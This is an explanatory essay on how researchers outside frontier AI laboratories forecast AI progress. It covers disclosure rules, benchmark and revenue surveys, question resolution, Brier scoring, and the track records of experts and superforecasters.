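# Forecasting AI progress from outside the frontier laboratories

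## What it means to forecast AI from outside a frontier laboratory

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect the economy and security. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. These frontier laboratories learn things about their own systems before outsiders do, if outsiders ever do. Yet most published forecasts come from research organisations, online forums, prediction platforms and independent analysts, who lack the laboratories' confidential information. It matters how much worse their forecasts are as a result.

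Inside information does not settle as much as one might expect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a product of the period: language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.)

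### What the laboratories publish and what they keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The act has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

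A large developer must publish its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report describing the model's intended uses, summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, and explaining outside evaluators' role in them. The report need not include the computing power used to build the model, the training data or the training methods, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The larger gap for forecasters is internal deployment, a laboratory's use of a model in its own work, often before the public has access. A developer must publish the report only when it releases a model to third parties. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to a state emergency office, normally every three months, and the act exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

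Disclosure beyond what the law requires is voluntary and has been shrinking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the indicators and the set of companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored lower than the year before. The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how much people use the models, and the effects of that use. Compute and usage are among the things forecasters most want to know.

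Test results are easier to find but less informative than they look. Most companies report their models' scores on evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their methods in too little detail for others to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

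Laboratories sometimes publish information they had previously kept private. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic released the prospectus for its planned share listing. Tully (2026), writing in Fortune, described it in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* as the first real look at the company's finances. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), in The Indian Express, the prospectus listed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spending of $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that the filing confirmed several earlier Reuters exclusives, so a careful reader of the news would already have had some of the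 financial information but could not have verified it.

### Degrees of being outside

Independent researchers have the same material as the public, which is the released models, the companies' announcements and the press, but they have more time to work through it. That time matters a good deal because public information takes a long time to assemble. Wan and colleagues needed a year to establish what 13 companies disclose. Some organisations do this kind of work continuously. Epoch AI tracks the computing power used in training, and METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

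Researchers outside the laboratories can learn a good deal from contacts inside them. Buck and Anders describe this from experience in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Buck, who narrates the essay, talks to laboratory staff all the time. Most of what his acquaintances in AI safety tell him is information their employers would not mind his having. Other researchers occasionally let slip something that sounds like an important commercial secret, and he gets good gossip about one company from friends at another. He guesses that he would now learn about as much from working at a laboratory as from seeing two and a half months into the future. Someone without his contacts would presumably learn more from such a job.

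Evaluators with early access are outsiders whom a laboratory allows to test a model before release. They can learn what the model does before the public does, but not necessarily how the company trained it or what is coming next. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies grant this access. Early access may also not improve anyone else's forecasts much, since an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can know the answer to a forecasting question and be unable to publish it.

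Even employees of a frontier laboratory see only part of its work, because laboratories restrict information internally. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive, but a fair amount remains. Insiders can also misjudge their own products. The public response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised the people who built it. Employees largely have to wait for news of competitors like everyone else, so for most purposes they are well-informed outsiders to other laboratories. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, it was much better than most staff at American laboratories appear to have expected.

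### Probabilities, projections and scenarios

People use the word "forecast" for at least three different products, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as another.

A probability forecast is the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

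A trend projection extends a measured series. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H × 2^(t/d). In December 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Three doublings would bring it to a 40-hour working week. At the average pace of 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until September 2027. If the doubling time were four months, it would take a year. Sarma and colleagues note signs of acceleration in the more recent data, so the forecaster has to decide which pace to use. The projected date also assumes that the trend holds, and the forecaster has to judge how likely that is.

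A scenario describes one possible course of events in causal detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which follows a path from the systems of 2025 to AI that automates AI research. Detail makes a scenario useful for working out what one would do in a given situation. Sarma and colleagues compare this use of forecasts to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. Detail also makes the whole story less probable, because every added event has to happen too. It is a mistake to read the year in a scenario's title as a firm prediction, or to dismiss the exercise because that particular story did not come true.

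### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Only the probability forecast has a standard scoring method. The first step is resolution, which means settling a question by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The question "Will AI be much better at mathematics next year?" cannot be resolved, because two reasonable people could look at the same results and disagree. A resolvable version would be "Will any model score above 90% on this named test, according to the test's public leaderboard, by 30 June?"

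Suppose Ana gives that event a 20% chance and Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, so Ben did better. If the event had not happened, Ana would have scored 0.04 and Ben 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

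Averaged over many questions, the score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the unpredictability of the event itself, which nobody can change. The first term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who raises a number to sound bold, or moves it toward 50% to sound safe, gets a worse score on average.

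One question is too little evidence to judge either forecaster. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so Ana may have been exactly right. This is why people look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If six of twenty questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 30% to all twenty is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which six to expect, and their average Brier score is 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster says 50% to ten of the questions, of which five turn out yes, and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17, entirely from knowing something about the individual questions.

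### When a forecast is meaningful

An accurate forecast can still be useless, so we call a forecast "meaningful" here only if it beats a simple baseline, gives an honest account of its uncertainty, and arrives in time to affect a decision.

The usual baselines for a forecast are "no change" and "the trend continues", and in AI the second is much harder to beat. Estimates collected by Sarma and colleagues show the computing power behind frontier models growing roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. A prediction of fivefold growth next year may well come true, but it adds nothing beyond extending the trend. Forecasters are useful when they predict where a trend will bend, or give a better probability than the trend implies that some threshold will be crossed by a given date.

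When enough of a forecaster's questions have resolved, we can judge their stated uncertainty by its calibration. No AGI questions have resolved, because AGI has not arrived, and a good record of predicting next year's test scores may not carry over. But we can check whether a forecaster's stated range was wide enough to cover their later changes of mind. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in only a year. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions, the community's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Anyone who gave a single year during that time claimed more precision than the subject allowed.

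How early a forecast must come depends on the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can largely follow observed changes in the economy, while security measures have to respond to capabilities, which may be dangerous before many people are using them. AI is advancing fast enough to leave little time to prepare security measures. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four laboratories released major new models, each of which briefly led the rankings. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an annual expert assessment, needed two interim updates by the end of the year.

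The second and third tests conflict because questions that resolve within months, which build a record others can check, leave little time to act on the answer. There is more time to act on questions about the 2030s, but almost no way to tell whether someone forecasting them is good at it or merely confident.

### Who relies on these forecasts, and who has a stake in them

Governments use expectations about AI when they write security rules and plan for job losses, and companies use them to plan their workforces. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. A worker deciding whether to retrain faces the same uncertainty with fewer resources, as do researchers outside the laboratories. Buck and Anders worry that if progress speeds up, being two months behind could make much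 of their research irrelevant.

The people who know most about AI progress work at the frontier laboratories, but they also have the most at stake in forecasts of it. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time of its S-1 filing, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the company's business plan as using AI to speed up AI development, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, any forecast by Anthropic of how soon AI will automate AI research is also a statement about its own commercial prospects. The laboratories also own the best data on the question, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes.

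Outsiders are less subject to this conflict, but they are not free of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who bet on prediction markets may hold stakes in AI companies. They also point out that forecasters and laboratory staff move in the same social circles, so both groups can make the same mistake at the same time.

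## Choosing questions that public information can answer

Outsiders can avoid much of the difficulty caused by the laboratories' secrecy by choosing carefully what to forecast. Benchmark scores and company revenues usually become public eventually. Laboratories measure other quantities themselves, such as how much AI speeds up their own research, and publish them when they choose to. Some events, including the arrival of AGI, have no agreed test, so even full access to a laboratory's records would not settle whether they had happened.

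### What an outsider can do with each

Questions about benchmark scores and revenue are the easiest to answer from public information. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and many benchmarks have a published history that a forecaster can extend. The outcome is known within months, and anyone can check it. Insiders may already know how the next model scores, but that advantage ends when the model comes out.

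Outsiders depend on what the companies report for quantities measured inside the laboratories. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures research uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research and development, because a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

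The choice of measure also matters a lot. Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of it. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August 2026. Either number is a defensible answer to the question of how much of Anthropic's research is automated.

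Outsiders can still forecast the published figure, as long as they remember that it is a company's description of itself. They can also make conditional forecasts, which estimate how much progress would speed up if a specified event happened. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters (generalists with proven records in forecasting tournaments). Sarma and colleagues think inferring the level of automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than measuring it, and they want the laboratories to track it in a standard format.

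People disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought it did, while 3.9% thought AGI impossible. The poll defined AGI for them as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. As this small poll illustrates, a definition is not enough to make a question resolvable without a way to check whether a system meets it.

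The best an outsider can do with such an event is to define it before giving a date, and to forecast distinct events separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. Readers who disagree with the first forecast at least know what it claims, but nobody could score it without a test of what a system is intelligent enough to do.

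### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

The best recent test of outsiders on short-range questions is a survey that the AI Digest, an online publication, opened in late 2024. Respondents forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff include Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*.

The 421 participants volunteered, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in the AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So the results represent junior, well-informed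 people who expect fast progress, not AI researchers in general.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
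| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | low | 60% | yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises to high | medium | 30% | yes |
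| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises to high | medium | 40% | category removed |
| OpenAI's model autonomy risk level rises to medium | low | 65% | yes |

Where the table gives two starting values, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best known score jumped.

### Why the benchmark forecasts did well

The median FrontierMath forecast was less than a point off, partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, and these errors nearly cancelled out when the two groups were pooled. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, entered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement. Anyone at OpenAI who knew o3's score that week would have had a much better starting point than she did.

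The measurements were messier than they look in the table. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but the question was settled using Epoch's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%. On RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, the final 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Epoch first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and called the forecast fairly close, but later raised the figure to 72.6%, so the forecast was off by nearly 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

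Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, where they underestimated the scores. Epoch infers two causes from the few dozen participants who explained their answers. Some thought the tasks sounded hard, so they did not extend the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. This second argument is about disclosure, not capability, and the forecasters who relied on it misjudged what the companies would publish. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters overestimated the scores. They argued, reasonably, that laboratories were optimizing for the benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the ceiling.

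### Why the revenue forecast missed by half

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is well above what the company earned over the year. Some participants may have confused the two. Cotra misread the question that way but concluded that the mistake had not affected her answer of about $17 billion, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

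The survey's starting figure for combined revenue, $4.7 billion, was out of date because it used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, while many participants were extrapolating a factor of two or three.

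Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. This looks like overconfidence about revenue, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because all 111 revenue ranges concerned a single outcome, and one exceptional year could make most of them wrong.

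Public concern is the only quantity that participants would have forecast better by predicting no change. A forecast of 0.45%, the average for most of 2024, would have been off by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast of 2% was off by almost 1.4. Some participants with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems.

### Forecasting a company's own risk ratings

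In practice, the four questions about OpenAI's risk levels asked what the company would decide rather than what AI can do, because OpenAI sets the levels under its own Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the question about persuasion could no longer be resolved.

The other three all resolved yes. The medians of 60%, 30% and 65% give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much. On the biological and chemical question, a model would reach "high" if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many participants focused on the first condition, and Epoch thinks they were right that models could not meet it. They also doubted the second, which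 GPT-5.2 appears to have met. When a question can resolve yes in two ways, forecasters have to estimate the chance that at least one of them happens.

### Short timelines did not mean better forecasts

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who gave later dates, but they were not more accurate. Their mean accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, where higher is better. The difference is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

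People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the results mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how far a high score carries over to real work.

If people with different dates for human-level machines predict benchmarks equally well, we cannot use their benchmark forecasts to tell whose date is right. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland notes that participants were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. Staff of the AI Futures Project did well (Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Kokotajlo 41st), but they did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

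The two organisations ran the survey again for 2026, with new questions on research uplift, and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover the calendar year, so they can't all be scored until it ends. In her own published forecasts for the end of 2026, Cotra expects $110 billion in combined annualized revenue, with a 20% chance that it is below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it is above $300 billion. Her median for the longest METR time horizon is 24 hours, and she points out that METR would need to build new tasks to measure one that long. Even a clear question about a public number can become unanswerable if AI progress exceeds what existing tests can measure.

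### How wording changes the answer

Wording matters even more for distant events. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them two very similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading venues.

The researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for all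 tasks, which is the date Sarma and colleagues cite, and 2116 for all occupations.

Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to the occupations question requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They mention two differences between the questions that may matter. Only the tasks question had people assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupations question, people had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job could plausibly lead people to give later dates, though the survey cannot confirm this.

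The form of the question also changed the forecast, even when the definition of the event stayed the same. The researchers asked a random half of respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (about 2057).

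The same pattern appears in the newest edition, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for all tasks moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved up to 2098. The gap between them shrank from 69 years to 56, which is still far larger than the five-year shift in the date for tasks. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and about 10% of the people invited replied. The researchers think the sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier laboratories, who publish less and less in the venues it was drawn from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

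Anyone quoting these surveys should therefore include the question with the date, and preferably give a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data, merges the two questions, and suggests reporting that experts see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote than the single year 2047, but it is much closer to what respondents believed.

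Errors can also arise in reporting people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that these are different quantities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of panellists to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid even though they see no chance of rapid progress.

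### Turning a vague question into a resolvable one

Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This definition makes the question "Will AI automate AI research by the end of 2027?" much clearer, but the question still cannot be resolved because no company will run the experiment.

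"Leading company" also needs a definition. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere describes how his forecasting group defined a leading laboratory as one that had, in the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition avoids a list of names, which a newcomer could make obsolete, but it requires data on the size of training runs, which companies increasingly withhold. Naming one company is simpler for this question.

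A resolvable version might read: "Will Anthropic publish, during 2027, an estimate that AI completed at least half of its AI research and development work in some month with only high-level human supervision?" The threshold is half because Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If Anthropic publishes nothing, the question resolves no. If the company changes its scale, a judge named in advance decides whether the new category is equivalent, and cancels the question if it is not.

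Naming a question's source and judge in advance prevents later arguments about whether a forecast came true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". It counted this as a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a ranking for web development, while acknowledging that the model did not lead overall. A reader who took the prediction to mean the overall ranking could fairly have called it a miss.

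The resolvable question differs from the original one. It covers only one company, relies on that company's measurements, and concerns the share of work that AI does rather than how fast research moves. Its answer also depends on what the company publishes, as well as on how much it has automated. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic reaches the threshold, a 70% chance that it publishes the figure if it does, and a 30% chance that it publishes a lower figure if it does not. The probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. If the question were instead cancelled whenever Anthropic published nothing, the probability would be 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. The forecaster's belief about automation is 50% in both cases, but a reader who saw only the 35% or the 70% could not work that out.

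Forecasters can rely less on any single question by asking several that overlap. Alongside the Anthropic question, they could ask about OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays and about scores on a benchmark of research tasks. If all three measures moved together, that would be better evidence than a change in any one. Sempere recommends such bundles but warns that they take more work to write and are dull to answer. He gives "disempowering humanity" as an example of a concept that stays ambiguous however many questions are asked about it. A question about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity would also resolve too late for anyone to use the answer.

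## Choosing whose judgement to rely on

Most outsiders begin their forecasts with other people's predictions, and have to decide whether to trust domain experts, superforecasters, the open crowds on platforms such as Metaculus, or the general public. Domain experts have a discouraging early record on AI, although they are the natural choice.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, which is near enough to excite people but far enough away that few will remember to check it. Researchers have since predicted earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether this reflects real progress or the same forecasting habit.

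The AI Impacts surveys are partial evidence against that. If researchers said "about twenty years" out of habit, their forecasts would always be the same number of years away. According to figures in Portfolio, researchers in 2016 saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 45 years, and that period fell to 37 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. They were evidently reacting to something. But the last two forecasts do fall within the suspicious range, and the changes show only that researchers no longer believed their earlier forecasts.

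### Whether anyone is an expert in this

One explanation for the poor record is that nobody has the right expertise. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Timelines* (2021), where he asked when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Answering this requires comparing AI models with brains, projecting the cost of training, studying economic growth over centuries and knowing how earlier waves of AI enthusiasm turned out. No job or degree covers all of that. AI researchers know part of it, but Karnofsky thought relying on them alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubted that a university discipline would fill the gap, because the work is closer to predicting an election than to studying how governments function.

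Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He expected sceptics to reply that the people discussing these questions were a small, homogeneous and insular group, and that everyone else should wait for a mature field to form. He answered that there might not be time to wait, that people find the flaws in an argument only when they take it seriously, and that anyone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will always be late. These are good reasons to prepare for transformative AI, but not to trust his estimates over anyone else's.

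In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco found Karnofsky's forecast reasonable given the reports he cited. But they objected that his definition was too loose to check against events, that he did not explain how much weight he gave each source, and that six of the nine pieces he cited came from his own organisation. The missing weights matter because the three sources with dated probabilities ranged from about 20% to 80% by 2100, so someone else could have used the same reports to defend a very different forecast.

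If credentials can't identify the best forecasters, we have to look at their records. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the first AI Impacts survey, gave reasons to doubt AI forecasts and reasons to trust them. They noted that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study, and that AI depends on breakthroughs, which are hard to predict. On the other hand, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and combining many people's predictions usually beats picking one person at random.

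People also often conflate several claims about superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a post for the research consultancy Arb, distinguishes the claim that superforecasters beat the public from the claims that they beat simple models, experts, and experts with classified information. The last claim would be especially encouraging for anyone outside a laboratory. But the best-known evidence for it compares superforecasters with a prediction market inside the American intelligence services, and it is unclear how well that market reflected what the analysts thought.

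### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

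In the first year, the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their forecasts. The forecasters also somewhat underestimated progress on a video-recognition benchmark, but overestimated progress on classifying images altered to fool the system.

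Steinhardt was surprised too. He had thought the forecasters' prediction of just over 50% on MATH by 2025 was aggressive, but the score reached that level three years early. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but he based this on conversations, since researchers had not registered forecasts he could check.

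The forecasters had some excuses. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so they would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have fallen outside it.

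In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and this time he did well. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd gave very similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters answered a month later, with more information, but still missed badly on MMLU. So Steinhardt and Metaculus looked calibrated in the second year, though two questions are far too few to establish that they were.

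He also compared domain experts with superforecasters, using forecasts for 2024 from a tournament described below. The 2024 results did not exist yet, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast as a stand-in. For each group, he took the benchmark score that the group had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. On MMLU, Metaculus gave a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' threshold and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts' threshold. On MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Both groups looked too pessimistic and overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

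The experts may have done better than the superforecasters simply because they had heard about a model called Minerva before they submitted their answers. Minerva had just scored 50% on MATH, yet in their initial forecasts for 2024 the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to foresee Minerva's result. A generalist who follows the news closely can have the same advantage as the experts.

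These contests also show one way that forecasts lose inside information. One person in both Hypermind's contest and the later tournament withdrew from the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Withdrawing was honest, but it removed one of the best-informed forecasts from the average.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Two benchmarks are weak evidence about open crowds in general. A broader test is the set of 111 questions on AI progress, with cash prizes, that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023.

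Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Prieto found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

The crowd was not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25 and adding more people no longer helped.

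A select group may have done better. In an earlier series, Metaculus had put questions about AI to some of its top forecasters and to AI safety experts, and they averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that resolved. But those questions were different and may have been easier, so the difference in scores may not be due to the forecasters. Some of the tournament's questions were also of doubtful relevance. Several concerned a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

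### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence directly comparing experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from both groups and asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute says it rewarded participants for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

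Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

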